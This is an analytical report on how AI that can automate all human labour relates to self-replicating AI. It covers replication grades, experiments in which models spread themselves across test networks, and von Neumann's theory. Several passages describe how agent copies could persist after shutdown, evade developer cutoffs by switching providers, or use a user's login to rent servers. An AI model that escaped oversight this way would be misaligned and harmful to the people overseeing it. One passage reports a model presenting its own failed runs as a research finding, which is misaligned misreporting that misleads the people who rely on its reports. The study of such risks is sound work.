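# How AI that can do all human work relates to AI that can replicate itself

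## The question and the terms it needs

AI that could do all human work and AI that could copy itself are two milestones people use to track progress in artificial intelligence. Labour-automating AI is an AI system, or a set of systems, that can do every job people do for pay, at least as well and as cheaply as they do it. Self-replicating AI can start working copies of itself and keep them running. Writers on AI often mention the two together, which raises the question of whether a system with one ability would have to have the other.

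Existing definitions do not settle how the two abilities are related. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AGI*, a briefing by the AI evaluation group METR, lists that definition with several others, and none of them mentions replication. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) names the two abilities separately. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. The paper's list of definitions does not establish which would come first.

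The question is hard partly because self-replication can look trivial or enormous, depending on what the copies have to survive. Computers copy programs easily. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human input, were already spreading in the 1980s, though none of them could do a person's job. Doing all human work is among the hardest tasks anyone has set for a computer, since it includes surgery, plumbing, contract law and running a chip factory. By that comparison, replication is a minor skill that a labour-automating AI would surely have.

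But suppose the copies must keep multiplying after every person has died. Ajeya Cotra, in a January 2026 post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, described what this would take with hardware like today's. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and buildings, mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations for the chips. To do this, an AI population would need nearly all the skills of an industrial economy, with no people to help when something broke.

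This report therefore distinguishes three grades of self-replication. In digital self-replication, an AI starts a working copy of itself on other existing computers without human help. In self-funded replication, the copies also obtain the money or computing they run on. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) sketches a design of this kind, in which an agent pays for its servers out of its earnings. In industrial self-replication, AI and its machines make everything that further copies need, including chips, power and robots, with no human work. Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for an AI population that has reached this grade and would keep growing without people.

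### What running a copy involves

A model is the trained program at the centre of an AI system. It takes an input, such as a question or a picture, and computes an output. Engineers build a network of simple connected units instead of writing out the model's behaviour as instructions. A training process then adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections, over a vast number of examples until the outputs are good. The trained weights are stored as numbers in a file, which a computer can copy like any other.

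The file may be large, which slows copying but doesn't make it hard. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, has 744 billion learned numbers and takes up more than a terabyte, according to *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). A connection of ten gigabits per second, which is common in data centres, carries a terabyte in under 15 minutes. Home broadband at 100 megabits per second would take most of a day.

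A copied model file does nothing until software loads its weights into memory and passes inputs through them. Engineers call this inference, and it requires compute, meaning the hardware and running time an AI needs. The model won't load without enough memory, and it runs slowly on slow chips. Tom's Hardware describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which fifteen television boxes, costing about $55 each, jointly ran a model with 26 billion weights. They produced 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a word or part of a word, so a page of text would have taken roughly a quarter of an hour.

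A bare model also cannot act. It produces text, which other software has to turn into actions. This ordinary software, called the scaffold, connects the model to its tools. It runs the commands that the model writes, feeds the results back and keeps a record for the next step. A model that takes actions through tools in this way is an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, distinguishes similarly between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

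To copy an agent, someone or something must get the weights and the scaffold onto another machine, then start inference and the scaffold there so that the new model can act. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) similarly includes model weights, application code and the runtime environment (the supporting software the code needs to run) in its definition of self-replication. Britain's AI Security Institute tests whether an agent can set up the weights and the agent script across a network of machines, and also whether the copy can then do the same task as the original.

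That check excludes a lot. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) also requires the replica to have the same functions as the original, and treats this as harder than installing some other freely available model. In Anthropic's experiments, GLM-5.2 spread model software across a small test network, but it installed the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each machine because the machines could not have held GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 therefore did not make another of itself, although it demonstrated most of the steps in replication.

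### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Whether one ability implies the other is a question about necessary and sufficient conditions. A necessary condition for something is one that must hold for it to be the case, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees it. Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, uses the example of air, which is necessary for human life. Air is not sufficient for life, since a person with plenty of air and no water will die within days. Because air is necessary for life, a person's being alive is sufficient for there being air. If rescuers find somebody alive in a sealed room, they know that the room has air in it, even though the person's being alive did not cause the air to be there.

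The claim that labour-automating AI implies digital self-replication means that the first is sufficient for the second or, equivalently, that the second is necessary for the first. On this claim, no AI could do every job without being able to start a copy of itself, so a single believable counterexample would defeat it. Such a counterexample would not affect the converse claim, that self-replication is sufficient for doing all human work. The converse needs its own argument, and computer worms already count against it at the digital grade, because they copy themselves but cannot do all human work.

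Most interesting claims about AI have the form "A implies B, provided that C", where C might be that somebody gives the AI a computer with room for a second copy. A person can accept such a claim and still doubt B because C seems unlikely. A can also be good evidence for B without guaranteeing it, as clouds are evidence of rain. A forecaster could use such a link, but a safety engineer who needed to rule something out could not rely on it much.

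### Skill, access, resources and disposition

The word "can" is also ambiguous. "This AI can replicate itself" might mean that it has the skill, that nothing prevents it, or that we should expect it to happen. An AI needs four things to actually replicate itself. Skill is the ability to carry out the steps. Access is the ability to reach what those steps require, such as the AI's own weights and a second machine that will accept its commands. Resources are the compute that the copy will run on and any money needed to pay for it. Disposition is a tendency to make the copy when possible, whether because a person instructed it to or because of what it learned in training.

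An AI agent that maintains a software firm's servers will probably succeed in copying itself if it is told to, knows how to install a model, can read its own weights, and controls enough idle machines to run them. A weaker model would fail partway through the installation because it lacks the skill. The agent would lack access if its weights were kept on the developer's own computers, where it could not read them, and it would lack resources if the machines were busy with other work. If it had the skill, access and resources but no instruction, and training had not inclined it to copy itself, it would go on maintaining the servers, and the firm would never learn that it could have copied itself.

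Bengio and colleagues use a coarser division in their account of loss of control, which they define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control very difficult or impossible to regain. They say this requires capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. They contrast an AI with access to cloud computing, which might create new computing resources or exfiltrate its weights, with a customer-service chatbot that has no such opportunities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also separates capabilities, propensities and outside factors. For replication, there is reason to split the environment into access and resources, because a system can have free access to a network on which no machine is large enough to hold it.

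Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report Anthropic experiments in which models of up to 30 billion learned numbers managed many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when they had to chain them together. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in a simplified test, but they were too big to fit on cheap devices. Albeu, in *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së* (2026), an Albanian news report that draws on TechCrunch, describes AI systems that have produced working copies of themselves in controlled tests. Outside the laboratory, they would still need lasting access to servers and a way to pay for them, and researchers regard both as serious obstacles.

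Most tests of replication measure only skill. The testers choose the task, so they don't measure the agent's disposition to replicate, and they commonly provide a target machine the agent can reach. RepliBench, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built at the AI Security Institute, goes further than most by dividing the problem into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, replicating onto compute and persisting there, but all four are still skills. The tests run in a sealed environment, with simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible, so an agent that passes the first part has shown that it knows how to get resources but hasn't obtained any.

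The four conditions are not independent. A sufficiently skilled system might gain access and resources by breaking into machines or earning the money to rent them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes making money and acquiring computers in its idea of autonomous replication, along with installing copies. How far skill can substitute for the other conditions matters a great deal here, because labour-automating AI is defined by its skill and price. The definition doesn't cover access to weights or passwords, or what the AI would tend to do if left alone.

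### Why the relation matters for catastrophic risk

Replication affects whether people can switch an AI off, and labour automation affects whether the AI needs people at all. If copies are running on machines that nobody has identified, they will keep running after the original is shut down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* concludes that measures such as shutting down servers would then become ineffective. That seems too strong as a general rule, since defenders could still eliminate the copies by finding them faster than new ones start. On labour automation, Scott Alexander points out in *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that if an AI killed everyone today, the power stations and data centres would stop running, and so would the AI. It would no longer have that reason to keep people alive if robots already did the mining, haulage and factory work. Cotra likewise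 argues that AIs would need to be self-sufficient before wiping out humanity, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us".

Neither writer treats the restraint as complete. Alexander allows for an AI with strange goals that don't include its own survival, and Cotra thinks that AI systems might take over the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Still, anyone who wants to know how close these dangers are has to assess both abilities, which would take much less work if one were a guide to the other. If labour-automating AI implied digital self-replication, a forecast of the year in which AI could do every job would also give a latest date for the first AI able to copy itself. Failing a sound replication test would also show that an AI was not labour-automating, whatever its scores on office work. If each ability implied the other, a single test or forecast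 would serve for both.

Without such a link, each ability needs its own test and forecast, and a mistake about this could have serious consequences. Zhou and Freeman estimated in October 2026 that, if small models kept improving at their historical rate, they would match the replication skill of GLM-5.2 by the end of the year. A model that fits on a television box may be useless for most jobs, so a government that treated the automation of work as its warning sign for replication could get no warning before such a model began to spread.

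## What "automating all human labour" covers

The best-known definition of AI by the work it can do comes from OpenAI's charter, which uses the phrase "most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to a majority of jobs, working hours or wages. In a country where office workers earn more than half of all wages, an AI that couldn't do physical work could meet the definition if "most" meant wages, while people still did all the building, cleaning and nursing. The charter also doesn't limit what the AI can cost. An AI that cost a thousand dollars an hour could outperform every accountant, but few firms would replace their accountants with it.

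OpenAI has used more than one test for AGI. According to the Tech Trenches newsletter article *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, the company's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the audience to the "AGI era". Asked about the term, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI did not explain at the launch how the model met the charter's definition. Profit is a poor substitute for that definition because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

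"A Definition of AGI" describes AGI in cognitive rather than economic terms, as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and each contributes a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning from experience. The definition deliberately excludes motor skills and specialised professional know-how, so even a score of 100% would fall well short of covering all human labour. A well-educated adult can't replace a heart valve or certify an aircraft, but an economy gets both done because different people spend years learning different trades.

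Replacement AI, their separate term for AI that makes human labour economically obsolete, comes much closer. It covers almost all tasks, including physical ones, and adds the price condition that OpenAI's definition lacks. "Almost" is still a problem, because everything else might depend on the few tasks left over. If AI could do all the work of a chip factory except repair one kind of machine, the factory would stop soon after that machine broke.

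Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Under the economic definitions, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI was actually substituting for labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the result is best read as a worked example.

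### Which work, and which systems

METR's working definition of AGI counts only work that isn't physical. The AI must do nearly all of that work as well as an expert would, including complicated projects that last for months. An electrician's job falls only partly within this definition. If half the rooms in a house lost power, an AI without a body might be very good at working out the likely fault from the owner's description, the wiring diagram and a few readings, but it would still need a person to crawl under the floor and replace a cable.

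Ethan Mollick uses a narrower standard in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, which requires an AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. Mollick calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this standard, and says that the standard leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. An AI could meet METR's definition or Mollick's and still be unable to do the work of a quarry. That limitation would have little effect on its ability to copy a file between servers, but a large effect on its ability to make the servers.

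The difference between capability and deployment is easier to state and just as easy to lose in an argument. A town hall may own an AI that can process parking permits and keep its clerks for years, because its records are on paper or the council has promised not to cut jobs. Neither reason has any bearing on whether the AI could do the work. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, builds the distinction into a mathematical model of an economy. If A is the capability of AI, the share of labour tasks that AI could technically perform is

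q(A) = 1 − e^(−βA)

where β is a positive number that sets how quickly the share rises. When βA is 1, AI could perform about 63% of tasks. Doubling the capability raises the share to 86%, and tripling it raises the share to 95%. The cost of replacing a unit of labour falls as capability grows, and once it reaches the level of wages, firms have a reason to speed up. The share of tasks they have actually handed over still moves only gradually towards q(A). Two economists could therefore give very different figures for how far AI had automated the same economy, if one counted what it could do and the other what it did.

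Song chose the curve for its convenient shape and did not fit it to data, so the percentages are only illustrative. On this curve, q(A) approaches 100% but never reaches it at any finite level of capability, so no AI could meet a definition that requires automating "all" labour. Real work may or may not have an endless tail of increasingly hard tasks. If it does, technology can approach full automation but never reach it, and people who wait for the last task to be automated before worrying about replication will wait too long.

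Wide deployment can bring an AI closer to copying itself without making it more capable. An AI may have the skill to run a data centre without being employed in one, but a firm that puts it in charge of a data centre also gives it access to machines it would otherwise lack.

It is also unclear whether the AI has to be a single system. OpenAI's charter refers to "systems", whereas Hendrycks and colleagues write of "an AI". Suppose a hospital has one program to read scans, another to handle billing and a third to control the cleaning machines, and that programs like these cover every job in the building. The hospital would then need no human labour, just as if one general system did all the work. But the programs would also have to handle the coordination between jobs. At present, somebody notices that a scan calls for a different operation from the one scheduled, warns the surgeons and reschedules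 the other patients. The hospital pays people to do this, so programs that left it to them would not have automated the hospital. Even if the programs could handle this coordination, each might be unable to do another's job, and the billing program might be unable to install software on a server.

### Tasks and whole occupations

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about the automation of tasks and of occupations, and the answers for the two were decades apart. According to Aguilera Briones, the median forecast was a 10% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which covers every occupation, the median forecast was a 50% chance by 2116.

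This 69-year gap is hard to explain, because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, it seems they could do every occupation too. Perhaps "occupation" made respondents think of responsibilities and relationships that "task" did not. Or perhaps people give unstable answers to questions about the distant future, and the wording swayed them. Either way, the survey is weak evidence about dates. The forecasts are also old, since they were made when GPT-4 was the strongest public model.

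A better reason to separate tasks from occupations is that errors accumulate over a job. Suppose a job consists of twenty steps, each of which depends on the one before, and an AI gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the AI completes the whole job only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). People also make mistakes at every step, but they often notice them later and go back to fix them. An AI that did the same would complete the job far more often, so the ability to catch its own errors may help more than another percentage point of accuracy on each step.

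In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe an error that went uncaught. They work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, and they gave leading models the kinds of work its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They marked the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The individual steps were mostly competent, but a reader who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion.

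The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier criteria first. If an employee had submitted the same work, every piece would have been rejected or sent back for revision. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered one, whereas the staff designer drew a clean, simple chart.

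The team had already removed chart-making from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 can make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates this task, and the people who used to make those charts still have jobs, with a slightly different mix of tasks. Automation can take over a large share of the tasks in an economy in this way before it eliminates many occupations, which may be part of what the researchers in the 2023 survey had in mind.

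### Jobs that require a person, and work without pay

Some jobs seem to require a human, however good AI becomes. An AI might write better judgments than any judge, but a legal system that only recognises human judges would treat them as drafts. Parents may want a person to look after their children, and readers of a memoir may want the writer to have lived the life it describes. If "every job" includes these, AI that automates all labour could be impossible for reasons unrelated to its abilities. Grace and colleagues dealt with this by telling respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from simply being human, such as being acceptable on a jury.

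This approach seems right, provided that it excludes only the status and keeps the work. An AI would still have to read evidence, weigh testimony, apply precedent and explain the result as well as a judge does. Only the rule that a human must sign the judgment would be excluded. Applied loosely, the exclusion could cover nearly any job. Someone could exclude nursing on the grounds that patients prefer people, when the real difficulty was that no machine could safely turn a frail patient in bed. A fair test is whether customers who couldn't tell the difference would still object on learning that a machine did the work. A patient who slept through being turned would probably not mind, whereas the reader of a memoir would feel cheated on learning that nobody had lived the life it described.

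If many customers are like that reader, people could keep earning wages even if AI can do everything else. The AI would then have all the necessary skills but would not meet the definition of Replacement AI, which requires human labour to be economically obsolete. This hardly matters for the technical steps of replication, since a server runs a command regardless of who typed it. It could matter for steps that legally require a person, such as opening a bank account.

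Definitions based on pay also leave out a lot of useful unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, cooking at home, nursing elderly parents and maintaining free software. Most of this work has a paid equivalent (restaurants pay cooks, for example), so an AI that could do every paid job would have nearly all the skills that unpaid work requires. The exceptions are activities that nobody would think of hiring out. One is starting a copy of oneself and keeping it running, which is in no job description because no worker has ever been able to do it. A definition based on paid jobs therefore cannot include self-replication directly. If the ability comes with labour automation at all, it must come through the skills that paid jobs require.

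### Where things stand in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* records that the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. In another, the AI had to make a minute-long animated advertisement for a tree-care company from only a recorded voiceover. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

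When the index came out, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, after giving it up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its drafts. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, against about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's comparisons in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). The commentator thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks this gain alone shows that the model can handle tasks that were previously impossible. Hinchcliffe also finds the trend striking, but cautions against treating 41.3% of these projects as 41.3% of the world's jobs.

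These scores depend on human judges. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own 3D model, which was malformed and had no surface textures. A judge had to open the 3D file and look at it to catch this. If an economy used AI both to do the work and to check it, people could therefore believe it was much more automated than it was.

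The index also gives a rough idea of price. The Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's spending at $150 a project. At a success rate of 15.8%, each acceptable result would cost up to about $950, well above the $580 that an average project is worth. A success rate of 41.3% on the same budget would lower that to about $360. The true costs are lower because not every project uses its whole budget, but a client would also have to pay somebody to separate the good results from the bad. The new model also sells for less than its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). On work of this kind, then, AI may meet the price condition before the quality condition.

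GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, covers a wider range of 44 occupations, but Tech Trenches notes that its tasks are one-shot, not whole jobs held over months. OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra and has since moved to an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this test than the previous Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Without the underlying scores, we can't tell from that gain how much of the work the model can do to a professional standard.

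Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval and the Remote Labor Index and expect progress on both to go along with real usefulness. They add that because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, even high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions. Epoch's follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), supports this. It tested six models on Epoch's tasks in November, and none met the standard for an employee. One of them, Fable 5.2, had just scored 41.3% on freelance projects.

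Another common measure is the time horizon, which METR developed mainly on software tasks. It is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually half, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Forecasters like it because a horizon that keeps doubling seems likely to reach tasks as long as a career. But this assumes that work which takes people longer is harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety checked this on the Remote Labor Index and found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Current models can finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, which professionals do quickly. A long time horizon on software tasks is therefore good evidence about software work, perhaps including the software work involved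 in replication, but much weaker evidence about all human labour.

The evidence on physical work is even more limited. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, but this does not show that it could do a real job such as replacing a cable under a floor.

### The sense used from here on

Labour-automating AI, whether one system or several working together, can do every paid job at least as well and as cheaply as people do. No system of late 2026 qualifies. The jobs include physical ones, for which the AI may use any machines it needs, as long as their cost is counted. It must be able to do each job from beginning to end, for months or years if the job lasts that long, with no person standing by to fix mistakes. It can qualify even if nobody has hired it. Its cost is compared with the wages people earned before AI competed with them, since otherwise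 workers could disqualify an AI by accepting a pay cut. Any part of a job that consists purely in being human doesn't count.

"Every job" here means any job that someone might pick, so an AI can qualify as labour-automating without doing all of them at once. It could qualify before anyone had built the enormous number of chips or started the many copies needed to replace the whole workforce.

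## What counts as self-replication

Someone or something would have to start those copies. If engineers did it, the AI would multiply without replicating itself, just as a popular novel does when publishers print more copies. Self-replication requires a thing to do at least some of its own copying, but it is hard to say how much. The mathematician John von Neumann worked this out for machines in general in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. His scheme still helps show what an AI would have to do itself and what it could leave to others.

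### Von Neumann's machine

Von Neumann started from the observation that living things have offspring as complicated as they are, and that evolution has produced complicated organisms from simple ones. This conflicts with his other observation, that machines seem able to make only things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another needs a complete description of it, plus equipment for carrying the description out.

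His way out was a machine with three working parts and a description. The constructor, A, takes a description of any machine and builds that machine. The copier, B, takes a description and duplicates it without carrying it out. The controller, C, makes A build the new machine, makes B duplicate the description, inserts the duplicate into the new machine and sets it loose. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, a book that Arthur Burks completed from von Neumann's papers and published in 1966, φ(X) stands for the description of a machine X. With an arrow for "produces", the three parts work like this:

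A + B + C + φ(X) → X + φ(X)

If X is a lathe, the result is a lathe with its description attached, and nothing has replicated itself. But X can be any machine, including the combination of A, B and C:

A + B + C + φ(A + B + C) → A + B + C + φ(A + B + C)

The original machine is still there afterwards, so there are now two, and the new one can do the same again.

The machine has to use the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as an object to copy. If it only copied the description, there would still be just one machine, and if it only followed the description, it would build a second machine that lacked one. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) points out that this second machine could not reproduce unless somebody gave it a new description.

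The constructor can't also build the description, because the description would then have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end. Von Neumann ran into a version of this problem when he designed his machine on a grid of squares. His notation lists the state of every square, separated by commas, and a machine that fills a rectangle of n squares needs a description at least 2n + 12 squares long. A machine of 1,000 squares needs at least 2,012, so it can't hold its own description inside itself. The copier solves this because, however small it is, it can duplicate a description of any length one mark at a time.

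A machine could also copy itself by inspecting its own parts and building what it finds. Von Neumann doubted that this would work in general, because probing a running machine sets off reactions that change what is being copied. A description of the machine avoids this problem because it doesn't change when it is read. AI models are easy to copy in this respect, since the weights of today's models normally stay the same while the model runs, and a program can read the weights file without changing it.

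The description can also cover an unrelated machine, F, which the constructor builds alongside each new copy. A random change to the part that describes F passes harmlessly to later generations. A change to the part that describes A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. Von Neumann suggested that real self-reproduction includes the ability to pass on changes. This let him exclude growing crystals, which repeat a pattern but nobody wants to call self-reproducing.

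### What the surroundings supply

Von Neumann imagined his self-replicating machine floating among a practically unlimited supply of ready-made parts, such as girders, muscles and devices for cutting and welding. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, compares the machine to an enormous Lego kit whose instruction manual is also made of Lego. Both the parts and the energy come from outside the machine. Von Neumann left the question of energy for later, and he admitted that taking the parts for granted had "thrown half of the problem out the window".

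How much a replicator achieves depends on how much of the copy comes ready-made. Von Neumann warned against choosing parts so large that they already do what one is trying to explain. A robot that clips a finished head onto a finished body has made another robot, but whoever made the heads and bodies did nearly all the work. He also thought it meaningless to call a machine fast or reliable without saying where it operates. Calling a machine self-replicating is likewise meaningless without saying what its surroundings supply. Two people who disagree about whether an AI can replicate itself may just be assuming different surroundings.

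Self-replicating software relies on its surroundings far more than von Neumann's machine does. Tierra is a simulated computer in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Taylor's *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* identifies which of von Neumann's parts each program carries. The program's instructions contain the copier, but the constructor and the controller belong to Tierra's operating system, which interprets the instructions and determines when each one runs. An AI agent that copies itself is in much the same position, because it needs an operating system, inference software and chips that others made to turn its files into a running agent.

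Surroundings can also rule out self-replication while allowing general-purpose computing, even though a general-purpose computer can run a program that prints its own code. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) gives an example using a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change state by a fixed rule that depends on their neighbours. Moving "heads" in it can carry out any computation, but a head stops for good if it meets another head or reaches a cell that another has marked.

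Cotler and colleagues proved that no active pattern in this world can multiply without limit. A program there could still print its own code, but printing doesn't produce another head to run it. This limit doesn't apply to real computers, but a company can impose a similar one. It might let an AI write and run any code on one machine, including a correct installation script for itself, while a firewall blocks it from reaching another machine.

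### The three grades

Digital, self-funded and industrial self-replication differ in how much the AI takes from its surroundings.

| Grade | What the AI does for itself | What its surroundings supply |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Gets a working copy running on another computer | Computers it can already use, power, repairs and somebody to pay |
| Self-funded | Also obtains the money or computing that the copies run on | Computers to rent or take over, power, repairs and people with money |
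| Industrial | Makes and maintains everything that further copies need | Raw materials, natural sources of energy and space |

At the digital grade, an employer may pay all the costs. At the self-funded grade, the copies have to get their own computing. They can pay for servers, as a self-sovereign agent would, or take over other people's machines, as computer worms do. At the industrial grade, the system makes its own computers rather than getting them from its surroundings. Closure, the share of its own parts, materials and work that a system supplies, is then complete, as it would be for Cotra's self-sufficient AI. Such an AI would not need to earn money, but it would still need the digital skills to load its files onto the new machines and start them.

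Digital self-replication happens "without human help", yet people run the data centres and power stations that it depends on. Help can sensibly be defined as work that somebody does for a particular copy, such as installing the model on a new machine. This excludes services that exist anyway, such as the local electricity supply. Telling an AI to copy itself doesn't count as help either, since the instruction supplies only the disposition and leaves all the steps to the AI. These distinctions don't matter at the industrial grade, which allows no human work of any kind.

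### What a copy has to contain

Some agents can copy themselves without moving either their model or their scaffold. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, describes how this works with OpenClaw, a free scaffold that anyone can download and connect to a model of their choice. A handful of text files distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another by setting out its character and instructions. These files total about 50 kilobytes, while a terabyte of weights is twenty million times as large.

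In the essay's example, Alice sets up an agent, names it BobClaw and tells it to copy itself to a hosting company. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login to rent a server, downloads OpenClaw onto it, copies its own text files across and starts the new agent. There are now two BobClaws with the same character and aims. In the typical case, both send their requests to a commercial model that runs on its developer's computers, and nobody has moved or copied the model's weights.

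The essay distinguishes this "personality self-replication" from the replication of weights, and expects it to arrive sooner because it takes much less skill. It also considers it less dangerous, closer to computer viruses, partly because the company that runs the model can refuse to serve the agents. An agent can get around a refusal by switching to another provider or to a model with public weights. At the time, though, few models were good enough to run such an agent for long, so a small number of companies had a good deal of control.

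In the comments, one reader objected to the name. "Personality" is too close to "persona", which people generally use for the character that a prompt and a particular set of weights produce together. The reader proposed "scaffolded system" for agents like BobClaw, and listed four things that could each count as an AI's "self":

- the weights
- a character, which might survive a change of weights
- a single conversation
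- a scaffolded system, meaning a model together with its tools, prompts and memory

Each of these could try to replicate, in its own way and with its own degree of accuracy. The essay's author replied that "scaffolded system" includes the model, whereas the point was that only the few identity files have to be transferred, because the model doesn't have to be copied and most of the scaffold is free to download.

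Both seem to be right about the other's term. "Scaffolded system" wrongly suggests that the whole system moves, while "personality" overstates how much the files determine. Another commenter observed that Claude has a fairly limited range of characters whatever prompt it receives, so BobClaw's behaviour must come largely from training, which the files don't contain. If the new BobClaw used a different company's model, the same files might produce a noticeably different agent. With a weak enough model, it might be unable to rent the next server, and replication would stop even though the files were identical to the original's.

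A copy has to carry whatever it can't count on finding at its destination. BobClaw can get OpenClaw from a public website and rent a model, but it has to bring its character files, which exist nowhere else. An AI whose developer keeps its weights secret would have to bring those too. An agent that runs on a model with public weights, such as GLM-5.2, wouldn't need to, because the new machine could download them. However, a copy that carries less depends more on people who can withhold the rest.

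It matters whether the copy runs its own weights or rents a model, because a developer can cut off a thousand rented BobClaws by closing their accounts but can't do this to a thousand copies that each run their own weights. From here on, unqualified "digital self-replication" means that each copy runs its own weights, wherever it got them. "Personality self-replication" means the cheaper kind, in which each copy rents its model.

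### Some hard cases

Suppose a script copies the weights file of a company's AI to a new server every night, and nobody runs the copies. After a month there are thirty new files but still only one running AI. This isn't self-replication, because the script has done the job of von Neumann's copier but nothing has done the constructor's. The files could still matter a great deal, since anyone who obtained one could run it. If the AI wrote and launched the script itself, it has completed one step of self-replication.

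In a cloud service, however, the copies do run. Cloud companies offer software that automatically starts more instances of a program when traffic rises, so a chatbot might go from ten instances to a hundred on a busy morning. Someone who only counted instances could mistake this for self-replication. Doubrovinski proves, for an abstract model of reproduction, that observation alone can't distinguish a machine that arises from its own description from one that something else copies, so one has to interfere with the process to find out.

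In Doubrovinski's test, an experimenter first changes various things about the parent to see what the offspring inherit. The inherited part is the code, and the part that each generation rebuilds from the code is the machine. The experimenter then removes the machine. If copies of the code keep appearing, the surroundings were doing the copying. The chatbot fails this test because an engineer could replace it with a program that did nothing, and the scaling software would still copy that program whenever traffic rose.

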